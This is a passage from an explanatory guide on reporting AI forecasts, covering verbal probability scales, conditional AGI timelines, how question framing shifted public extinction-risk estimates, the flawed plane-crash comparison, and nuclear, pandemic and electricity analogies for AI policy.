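| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Most forecasters lost less than 1% of their accuracy with seven categories, which supports only a modest claim about how much information is lost by using words. The large losses came from scales with only two or three levels, and the best forecasters lost the most.

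The superforecasters' percentages overstate the effect of rounding because their errors were tiny to begin with. Someone who gives a 99% chance to an event that then happens gets an error score of 0.0001. Rounding her forecast to 83.3%, the middle of the top third, raises the score to 0.028, which is 278 times as high, although both forecasts were good. For the median question, rounding raised superforecasters' errors by 1.7% with seven categories, 55% with three and 142% with two.

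The tournament's forecasts were also short-term, made an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues point out that their data can't show whether the same precision is worthwhile for forecasts several years ahead, which include most of the important forecasts about AI.

Rounding to the middle of each category works only if readers know where the middle is, and the climate studies suggest that most don't. If an event has a 95% chance and a reader takes "very likely" to mean 70%, the reader's expected Brier score is 0.11, compared with 0.0475 for someone told "95%". On a scale with seven terms, misreading the word can therefore add far more error than rounding the number.

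### The case for words

Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words, because words feel more natural and don't suggest more precision than the speaker has. Words also make it easier for a group to publish a joint conclusion, since experts who would say 65% and 85% can both accept "likely". Budescu and colleagues think this partly explains why the IPCC chose words, but suspect that readers' interpretations often vary more than the authors' opinions. A group can also publish the range of its members' estimates. In 1951, the State Department would have learned more from "our estimates range from 20% to 80%" than from "a serious possibility".

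The most common objection to numbers is false precision. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives this as its reason for using words, because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data. Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what distinguishes a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Friedman and colleagues found that removing the finer distinctions made short-term forecasts worse, so those distinctions reflected more than conviction. Writers can also avoid false precision by rounding, as in "about 20%", or by giving a range, as in "15–25%". About three quarters of the tournament's forecasts were multiples of five percentage points.

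The last objection is that many readers are bad with numbers. Kent admitted that a reader with no feeling for odds would get little from carefully chosen odds. *The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication*, a review of the research, accepts this as a reason not to give numbers in every case. But people often prefer to get numbers, which can increase comprehension and trust and make people less likely to overestimate risks. The review recommends reducing readers' effort, for example by doing the arithmetic for them.

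A writer can serve both kinds of reader by giving the number and the word together, as Budescu recommends. There is less evidence from government, but the CIA's review of *War and Chance* mentions that Canada's intelligence assessment office experimented with numbers "to great effect". Whether officials also make better choices with numbers is a separate question.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

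Communicators sometimes leave out uncertainty because they worry that readers will trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. People read a figure on a topic such as global warming or immigration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that it was uncertain.

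Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This is another reason to write "between 15% and 25%" rather than "the figure is uncertain".

The experiments were about existing facts, such as official statistics, and readers may respond differently to forecasts. They already expect forecasts to be uncertain, so a range might reduce their trust even less. But AI forecasts often have ranges of several decades, and some readers may conclude that the experts know nothing.

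### "Plausible" in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers, describes the uncertainty about progress up to 2030 mostly in words. Its summary states that "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Later, it presents four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, and calls all four plausible.

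"Plausible" isn't on any of the three official scales:

| Level | IPCC | UK intelligence | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | Above 99% | 95% to just under 100% | 95–99% |
| Very or highly likely | Above 90% | 80–90% | 80–95% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 55–75% | 55–80% |
| Around even | 33–66% | 40% to just under 50% ("realistic possibility") | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 25–35% | 20–45% |
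| Very or highly unlikely | Below 10% | 10–20% | 5–20% |
| Remote or exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% | Up to 5% | 1–5% |

The same word means different probabilities on different scales, so a writer who uses one of these words has to name the scale or print the range. The UK scale also has gaps between its bands. The median expert's forecast of a 50% chance that AI will manage eight-hour tasks by 2030 falls in one of these gaps, so a British analyst would have no standard term for it. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* require analysts to explain any wording from outside the scale.

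In the Safety Report, "plausible" works much like Kent's "possible". A policymaker learns that each outcome could happen, but not whether the report would give dramatic acceleration a 2% or a 40% chance. Kent would also have objected to "plausible that progress could", because he told analysts not to combine two expressions of possibility, as in "it might be possible".

The Safety Report has a good defence under Kent's rule, however, because he reserved "possible" for cases where nobody could estimate the odds. The Safety Report says that researchers can't reliably predict when AI will gain particular capabilities, and concludes that governments should plan for several scenarios. That advice doesn't require exact odds, but it doesn't help a minister decide how much of a limited budget to spend on each scenario.

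The same chapter does contain some numbers. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% for experts in AI forecasting and 8% for superforecasters. A writer could use these figures to make the part about acceleration more specific. On the UK scale, the verbal version would be:

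"AI forecasting experts think it highly unlikely that AI will soon make six years' worth of progress in two, and superforecasters think it even less likely."

The numerical version would be:

"AI forecasting experts give a 20% chance that AI will soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while superforecasters give 8%."

Both sentences follow the rules, but many readers would dismiss something "highly unlikely" and take a one-in-five chance seriously. With the number, readers can judge for themselves how much a 20% chance matters. Both sentences are also narrower than the original, because they replace "accelerate dramatically" with one definition and leave out the other outcomes. A writer who has no forecast for a plateau should still call it possible.

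The Safety Report also contains a less obvious verbal probability, in its key development that AI agents can now "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Its technical notes put the time horizon for 80% success at 20 to 30 minutes, so "reliably" seems to mean that the agent fails about one time in five. Readers may expect a higher success rate from that word, since few people would call a car reliable if it failed to start one morning in five.

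### Probability and confidence in the evidence

The median expert gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do eight-hour tasks by 2030. A coin has the same chance of landing heads, but the coin's 50% is based on far better evidence and won't change when a new model is released.

UK intelligence analysts give a probability and separately rate their confidence in it as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. Readers can use it to judge how easily new evidence could change the estimate.

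Writers often confuse probability with confidence. Friedman and colleagues discuss the US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". The main judgments didn't use any of the standard probability terms, so readers couldn't tell whether the NSA thought this was less likely or just had weaker evidence.

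A reporter could describe the eight-hour forecast as "a roughly even chance by 2030, though this estimate could easily change, because it depends on one set of software tests and a single new model can move the trend by months". The reporter shouldn't attribute "low confidence" to the experts, because the published result includes no such rating.

### Reporting a forecast that covers many dates

A forecast of when something will happen is usually a probability distribution over many years. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 20% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 6% in 2031. The remaining 47% is spread thinly over later years, with some left for the chance that it never arrives. Her most likely year is 2029, but she gives the milestone only a 37% chance of arriving by the end of that year. Her median is 2031, the year when the cumulative probability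 passes 50%.

"She predicts 2029" (her most likely year) and "she predicts 2031" (her median) could therefore both describe the same forecast. Either would mislead most readers, who would take it to mean "around then, give or take a year", although she thinks the milestone is nearly as likely to come after 2031 as by then. The difference between the most likely year and the median also caused confusion about the scenario *AI 2027*. A writer should usually give the median, a range, and the probability that the date falls inside that range.

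Disagreement between groups needs a separate sentence. Combining the panel's three medians for eight-hour tasks into "between 2028 and 2037" doesn't give an interval with a known chance of containing the answer, because each group could be quite unsure of its own date and all three could be wrong in the same direction.

### The experts' forecast for general AI

A distribution is even easier to misread when it has a condition. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The question defined AGI as a commercially available AI that can outperform the 90th percentile of human professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote to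 the institute's post gives a different definition, based on top human performance, so anyone quoting the result should say which definition they mean.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. If that happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The institute's heading gives the median forecast as 2050, and many readers will conclude that the experts see an even chance of AGI by then. But the experts' 50% applies only to futures in which the panel does agree before 2100. The overall chance for any year is

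$$P(\text{by year } y) = 0.8 \times P(\text{by year } y \mid \text{before 2100})$$

where the vertical bar means "given that it happens".

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so a straight line between those years gives about 2057. The date is probably slightly earlier, because the experts expect the chance to grow more slowly in later years. Dropping the condition therefore makes the even-odds date several years later.

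This calculation is also approximate because it multiplies medians from different questions. Suppose three experts give 40%, 80% and 100% as the chance of agreement before 2100, and 50%, 90% and 20% as the chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes before 2100. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 20%, 72% and 20% for agreement by 2050, with a median of 20%. The institute could calculate the exact figure from each expert's answers. Anyone who has only the published medians should write "roughly".

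The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047. The two groups' conditional medians differ by only three years, while the middle half of the experts' conditional distribution covers 26 years, so uncertainty about the date is much greater here than disagreement between the groups.

On the UK scale, the experts' overall forecast would make AGI "highly unlikely" by 2039, a "realistic possibility" by 2050 and "likely" by 2065. A minister who read only the first phrase might decide that nothing needs doing for a decade, so a short report should give the numbers:

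In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the survey's panel will agree that AI can outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work. The experts' combined answers imply roughly a 20% chance of this by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and superforecasters gave similar answers. These are personal judgments about events decades away, and nobody yet knows how accurate such forecasts are.

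## Comparing a small probability with everyday risks

Forecasts of AI's worst outcomes involve much smaller probabilities than forecasts of its abilities, and people's answers can change enormously depending on how a researcher asks for them. In 2022, alongside a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Williams, who described the survey with the institute, says they were largely from the UK and the US. When the institute asked for a percentage, the median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

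The institute then surveyed the same group again and showed them ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time people had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

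The public's estimate for all causes fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. Its estimate for AI fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Among 8 billion people, a 2% chance that everyone dies amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. A government weighing costs and benefits would spend very different sums on those two risks. The gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters was far smaller than the gap between the public's two sets of estimates. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much.

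### Why the answers fell so far

The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the fall. People had also answered the question once before, which may have affected their second answers. Separating the causes would require giving each combination to a different random group, and the two surveys covered only two of the six combinations below.

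| Format of the answer | No examples | Common events as examples | Rare events included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | – | – |
| 1 in X | – | – | 1 in 30 million |

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed testing two of the missing combinations. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would answer in 1-in-X format after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident over a lifetime (1 in 100).

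One explanation for the fall is anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview with the institute's research director, gives some support for this. Karger says when the institute repeated the survey without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number on the list. He isn't sure whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or just wanted to say the risk was very low.

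Asking for a percentage may anchor people's answers too. People usually see percentages between about 5 and 95, as in election forecasts, and hear "one in a million" in talk about lotteries. Somebody who thinks extinction is very unlikely might therefore write 2% in one survey and 1 in 30 million in the other, and mean much the same by both. Karger recalls Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, calling herself an optimist about AI causing extinction and then putting the chance at "maybe like 15%". But people can still give tiny answers as percentages. In the percentage survey, the public's median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.001%.

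The most likely explanation seems to be that most people had no stable number to report, because someone who has never needed to distinguish 1 in 50 from 1 in 30 million will rely on cues in the question. If so, neither figure is "what the public thinks", and a reporter who prints one should also print the other.

Reference events can also improve an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the chance of dying from lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer is about 1 in 50,000, so her error shrank from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of 1.4. The comparison helped because she could reason that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, but nobody has comparable knowledge about human extinction.

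### Whether experts would change their answers too

Speaking personally in the discussion of the institute's announcement, one of its employees argued that the wording probably mattered less in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views on the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter accepted this but replied that an effect much smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still be huge. If the 1-in-X question lowered the superforecasters' answer a thousandfold, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the question on either group.

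The way a question is asked also affects specialists in other fields. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes cancer specialists who marked probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They found the line uncomfortable to use and seemed to space their marks to look neat. Asking them to imagine 100 patients instead didn't solve the problem, because the cancer was rare in the Netherlands and they struggled to picture so many patients with the same characteristics. Forecasters of extinction lack both relevant data and feedback on how earlier judgments turned out. Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that experts often give invalid probabilities when they lack either.

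The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Those results can't show whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is closer to the true risk of extinction.

The institute has planned more direct tests. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, proposes checking whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and whether they judge such probabilities accurately in simulated worlds where researchers know the answer. Morris also suggests asking forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as a lightning strike. A reader of the post thought these comparisons worth exploring and proposed, among other ideas, having forecasters choose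 a rough power of ten first and then a more exact figure. This is more abstract than a comparison with lightning, but it doesn't require people to know how common lightning strikes are.

These tests matter for policy because some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell a 0.000001% risk from a 0.001% risk, governments should treat both as 0.001%. The same reader objected that people who make this mistake probably mostly overstate the risk, saying 0.001% when they mean something far smaller.

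Karger told Rodriguez that in an early experiment some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part and he didn't know whether the result would hold. The journal version of the tournament's results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), acknowledges that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to forecast rare or unprecedented events.

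### Percentages, "1 in X" and risk ladders

The format also affects people who only read a probability. In "1 in X", a bigger number means a smaller risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second is more likely because 700 is the larger number. Pighin and colleagues reported in 2011 that a medical risk written as "1 in X" seems greater than the same risk written with a larger first number, so 1 in 200 can seem worse than 5 in 1,000. Sirota and colleagues pooled the evidence in 2014 and found that this effect was real but smaller than the early studies suggested.

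Weather researchers disagree about whether people understand frequencies, such as "5 times in 100", better than probabilities. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes an experiment by Joslyn and Nichols in which the probability format worked better, contrary to earlier research. Another experiment found a bigger effect from matching the number to the decision. People deciding whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots made few errors when given the chance of winds above that speed, but far more when given the chance of winds below it. Writers should therefore give the chance that the harm happens, so that readers don't have to subtract.

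Communicators sometimes arrange several risks on a risk ladder, a vertical scale with the greatest risk at the top. Sandman, Weinstein and Miller tested ladders for radon and asbestos in 1994 and found that people felt more threatened when their own reading appeared higher up, even if the risk was the same. Extending a ladder at one end can therefore make readers more or less worried.

### Which comparisons people accept

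Most advice on comparing risks goes back to a 1988 manual that Covello, Sandman and Slovic wrote for chemical plant managers. They sorted comparisons into five ranks by how acceptable they expected a plant's neighbours to find them. The top rank includes comparing a risk with the same risk at another time, a safety standard, or another estimate of the same risk. The bottom rank is for comparisons between unrelated risks, such as a plant's emissions and driving. Neighbours may hear such a comparison as an argument that people who drive have no right to complain about the plant.

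By this ranking, comparing the experts' 3% with the superforecasters' 0.38% is among the best comparisons, and comparing either figure with the risk from lightning is among the worst. The 2023 statement that named pandemics and nuclear war alongside AI is harder to rank because it compared priorities without giving probabilities.

In 1990, Roth and colleagues tested the ranking by asking four groups of people to judge 14 example statements from the manual. They found no correlation between people's ratings and the predicted ranks. Slovic, Kraus and Covello defended the ranking in the same journal, partly by arguing that reactions depend on the setting. A person calmly rating statements about an imaginary plant may not react like someone at a public meeting who distrusts the manager.

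That is a reasonable defence, but the ranking still depends mainly on its authors' experience. Acceptability is also a different aim from understanding, since people can accept a comparison that misinforms them. The case against comparing AI with lightning is stronger if it rests on what the two numbers mean.

### One number counted, the other judged

Even a familiar risk can be hard to quote. Likelier, a website about odds, cites US National Weather Service figures of a 1 in 15,300 lifetime chance of being struck by lightning and 27 lightning deaths a year between 2009 and 2018. With about 325 million Americans, 27 deaths a year is an annual risk of death of about 1 in 12 million, or about 1 in 150,000 over an 80-year life, which is twice the figure in the institute's survey. A newspaper could call any of these "the odds of lightning". The figures also go out of date. *Lightning Strikes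 Twice* (Campbell, 2023) reports that US lightning deaths fell by more than 80% between 1968 and 2022, mainly because weather forecasts improved.

Anyone can correct a wrong estimate of the risk from lightning by counting deaths, but there is no such count for extinction caused by AI. The two estimates can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust even when the numbers are equal. Karger suggests studying questions that fall between these two cases, such as the chance that lightning kills a random person 50 years from now. Past deaths would help with that forecast, though less than with next year's.

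People also judge risks by whether they chose them. Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that the public accepts voluntary risks about a thousand times as great as involuntary ones. Later researchers disputed how much of that difference was due to choice. Still, a climber who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of death hasn't agreed to let a company impose the same risk on her.

The harm also differs. If every American had a separate 1 in 150,000 chance of dying from lightning, about 2,200 people would die and everyone else would go on living. With a 1 in 150,000 chance of extinction, most likely nobody would die, but if extinction did happen, everyone would die and there would be no later generations. The expected number of deaths among Americans alive today is the same in both cases. In the tournament, "extinction" meant a fall to 5,000 people or fewer, a loss of about 99.99994% of today's population.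 One reader of Morris's post suspects that many forecasters were imagining a less complete disaster.

### "Would you board this plane?"

The best-known risk comparison for AI has all these problems. In a 2023 New York Times essay, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance it will crash. They then cited AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which the median researcher gave a 10% chance that people's inability to control future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

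The comparison shows vividly that 10% is a large risk when the harm is death, and that the warning comes from people who work on the technology. But an aircraft engineer who gave a 10% chance of a crash would probably have found a specific fault and could cite tests and thousands of earlier flights, whereas the AI researchers were judging something that has never happened.

Their answers also depended on the question's wording. More than 700 researchers responded to the survey, but only 162 answered the question about losing control of AI. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about future AI advances causing the same outcome, without mentioning loss of control, the median was 5%. It should have been at least as high as the median for the narrower question, since losing control of AI is one way for AI advances to cause extinction.

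The 10% figure had no time limit, while a flight lasts a few hours. A passenger can also refuse to board and take another plane, but one person can't opt out of a risk to all of humanity. The comparison understates the harm too, because a crash kills only those on board.

The plane comparison's most serious weakness is that it gives the same answer for almost every estimate in dispute. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, put the risk of death in commercial flying at 1 in 13.7 million boardings for 2018 to 2022. Airlines operate very roughly 100,000 flights a day. If each flight had a 0.38% chance of crashing, which is the superforecasters' figure for extinction, about 380 would crash every day. Nobody would board a plane with a 10%, 3% or 0.38% chance of crashing, so the comparison can't help a reader decide among those estimates. At the public's other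 answer, 1 in 30 million, the plane would be safer than a real commercial flight. A sceptic and a worried expert could therefore each use the comparison to support their own view by choosing the number.

### Setting out a small risk

A writer should first choose one denominator for every number in the passage. For the tournament's estimates, 10,000 is large enough to avoid decimals. The writer then pairs each estimate with one reference event that is more likely and one that is less likely, so that readers don't anchor on a single event. Dice are useful because their odds are exact and they don't involve questions of choice or harm. The writer gives each probability as both a percentage and a frequency, with its source.

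| Event | Percentage | Chances in 10,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die lands on six | 16.7% | 1,667 | Arithmetic |
| AI causes extinction by 2100, according to AI experts | 3% | 300 | Median judgment in the 2022 tournament |
| Two dice both land on six | 2.8% | 278 | Arithmetic |
| AI causes extinction by 2100, according to the public | 2% | 200 | Median of college graduates giving a percentage |
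| Three dice all land on six | 0.46% | 46 | Arithmetic |
| AI causes extinction by 2100, according to superforecasters | 0.38% | 38 | Median judgment in the 2022 tournament |
| Four dice all land on six | 0.08% | 8 | Arithmetic |

The public's second answer would be 0.0003 in 10,000, which few readers could picture. A note can instead give both answers out of 30 million. The answer was 600,000 in 30 million when people gave a percentage, and 1 in 30 million when they gave odds after seeing the examples.

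## Choosing and checking an analogy with an earlier technology or danger

Dice can show how large a 3% risk is, but to explain how AI might cause a disaster, or whether a government could prevent one, people usually compare AI with something that has already happened, such as the nuclear arms race, the Covid pandemic or the electrification of factories. While comparing AI to a job title involves unstated assumptions about what one system can do, a historical analogy involves assumptions about a whole society, including how fast AI will spread and who will be able to control it.

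### How an analogy leads to a conclusion

The psychologist Dedre Gentner published an influential account of analogy, called structure-mapping theory, in 1983. An analogy connects a familiar case, the base, to a less familiar one, the target. In "an atom is like the solar system", the reader matches the nucleus with the sun and an electron with a planet. The sun is hot and yellow, but nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow. Readers mostly ignore such features and carry over the relations between the objects, especially relations that belong to a chain of causes:

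$$\text{CAUSE}\big[\text{ATTRACTS}(\text{sun}, \text{planet}),\ \text{REVOLVES AROUND}(\text{planet}, \text{sun})\big]$$

Replacing "sun" with "nucleus" and "planet" with "electron" gives the new claim that attraction keeps the electron in orbit. This is only a guess, because the theory describes how people reach conclusions from an analogy and doesn't guarantee that the conclusions are true. In this case, the nucleus does attract electrons, but physicists gave up the idea that electrons travel around it like planets.

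The same procedure works for AI. Inspectors can limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Anyone who concludes from this that inspectors could limit the spread of dangerous AI has to identify something that AI needs and that is similarly hard to make. If there is no such thing, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if AI and nuclear weapons are alike in many other ways.

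One analogy rarely covers everything a reader needs to know. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) describes how teachers compare electric current to flowing water, which reassures students but leaves some wondering how the water gets into the wires. Different analogies can also make different relations easy to see. Gentner and Gentner (1983) found that people who pictured current as water did relatively well on questions about batteries, while people who pictured a moving crowd did relatively well on questions about resistors.

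### Three analogies side by side

| | Nuclear weapons | Pandemics | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What matches | Rivalry between states; possible catastrophe; civilian and military uses | Repeated doubling; early stages that look harmless | Many uses; firms must reorganise before they benefit |
| What doesn't | AI has no ingredient as scarce as enriched uranium, and most of its uses are peaceful | A virus spreads by itself and benefits nobody; companies build and sell AI | Electricity can't write code, carry out plans or help with research |
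| Implied speed | A sudden breakthrough | Faster than institutions can respond | Decades |
| Implied control | Possible while few governments have the key material | Easier early than late | People stay in charge, as with other tools |
| Suggested policy | Treaties, inspections and licences, or a race to be first | Monitoring, preparation and early emergency measures | Ordinary regulation, and better defences against misuse |

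The median expert's eight-hour forecast, an even chance by 2030, is about what AI will be able to do. These analogies are about what happens before or after AI can do it, so a writer who adds one to the forecast is making a second forecast, usually without a probability or a source.

### Nuclear weapons

Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have all compared AI with nuclear technology, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. People have drawn different lessons from the comparison. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Altman suggested an equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants in one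 country.

People have used the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons to support opposite policies. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes the US Department of Energy's announcement that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman used the same comparison to call on the United States and China to regulate AI together. The department was thinking of the race to build the bomb, while Friedman was thinking of the arms control that came later. Both happened, so the analogy doesn't help a policymaker choose between racing and negotiating.

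The analogy is strongest on rivalry, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to accept dangers it would otherwise refuse, whether the technology is a bomb or a computer program. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this for ordinary uses of AI. They argue that nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents. There was no arms race in nuclear power, because an unsafe reactor mostly harms the country that runs it and public fear held the industry back. But they explicitly leave out military AI, where the comparison with weapons is most convincing.

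The nuclear analogy is much weaker on control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that limiting nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that even then the limits were enforceable only because the weapons are so hard to build without enriched uranium. The main techniques for building AI are public, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

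Advanced chips could be compared to uranium, since few companies can make them. The comparison is reasonable for training new leading models, but not for using a model that anybody can already download, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept export controls on chips as a modest measure but expect them to do little to keep dangerous abilities out of reach.

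Counting is also a problem for comparisons with arms control, because treaties often limit the number of weapons and let each side check the other's total. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI this way, because AI is a general-purpose capability and not a class of weapon. Biological weapons may be a closer comparison in this respect. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, which matches dangerous technologies with the treaties that govern them, notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has only limited means of enforcement. Comparing AI with biological weapons would therefore convey the danger without implying that inspectors could contain it.

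### Pandemics

In March 2023 the columnist Ezra Klein compared the state of AI to the early weeks of Covid, when lockdowns were clearly coming but anyone who told their family to stock up sounded foolish. His point was that something that keeps doubling can grow too fast for institutions that need months to decide, and that it looks unimportant until shortly before it is overwhelming.

This relation holds only if AI progress keeps doubling, and how much it matters depends on how long the response takes compared with the doubling time. When cases double every three days, as in the earlier epidemic example, a month's delay multiplies them about a thousandfold. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, a law that takes two years to pass comes into force after six doublings. By then the horizon would have grown 64-fold, from about three hours to about 200 at 80% success. That is a serious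 delay, but a legislature has far more time to notice the trend and change course than a health ministry had in March 2020.

The causes of growth are different too. A disease spreads without anyone deciding to spread it, and an epidemic slows when few people are left to infect. AI improves because companies pay for chips, electricity and researchers, so progress could slow if investors withdrew their money. AI that speeds up AI research would create a feedback loop more like infection, though Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of that research to increase gradually. Readers therefore can't use the pandemic analogy to predict when AI progress will level off.

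Closing schools to stop a virus has drawbacks, but the virus itself has no benefits to give up. Slowing AI, however, might delay a useful medicine. A writer who uses Covid to argue for emergency limits on AI has to argue separately that the danger outweighs such benefits, because the analogy leaves them out.

A safer conclusion is that governments can prepare for AI without knowing when a particular model will arrive. Health agencies can monitor diseases and store equipment before they know which virus will come next. Governments could likewise protect hospitals' computers and set up ways to report AI incidents.

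### Electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as evidence about how long economic change takes. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption by people and organisations as separate processes. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

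Narayanan and Kapoor offer evidence that at least part of this causal chain applies to AI. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are now two years old. The expert panel's median forecast for 2030 is 18% of work hours, which would mean much faster growth than electricity's history suggests but would still leave most work hours without AI.

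*AI as Normal Technology* also predicts that people will stay in control. This doesn't follow from the history of factories, because dynamos had no goals that could conflict with their owners'. The essay supports it with a separate argument that AI won't be much more capable than people who use AI. It makes two predictions that could show this argument to be wrong if they fail: AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The Hindustan Times has already reported that AI beats some of the best human forecasters. If that holds up for geopolitical questions and against well-equipped teams, the case for easy control gets weaker, but the case for slow adoption stays about as strong as before.

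*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, objects that AI's gradual effects don't show that it is continuous with past technologies, and so don't justify calling it "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan seems to expect something like artificial general intelligence within a few decades, and doubts that "normal" is the right word for machines that can replace people in much of what they do. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, defends the label on the grounds that electricity was also normal in this sense and nobody thinks it was unimportant. Still, a reader who sees only the title *AI as Normal Technology* will probably take "normal" to mean "minor".

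The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic part of the argument but not the part about safety. He argues that AI's abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this could justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree about the remedy but concede that slow adoption by organisations doesn't delay an attacker. They had based their argument about misuse on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and electricity's slow spread through factories isn't evidence about which side benefits.

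Choosing the wrong analogy could do harm because different analogies support conflicting policies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power if AI turns out to be like electricity. Making powerful models widely available would avoid that concentration but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They doubt that a compromise between the two policies would work.

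### The 2023 statement on extinction

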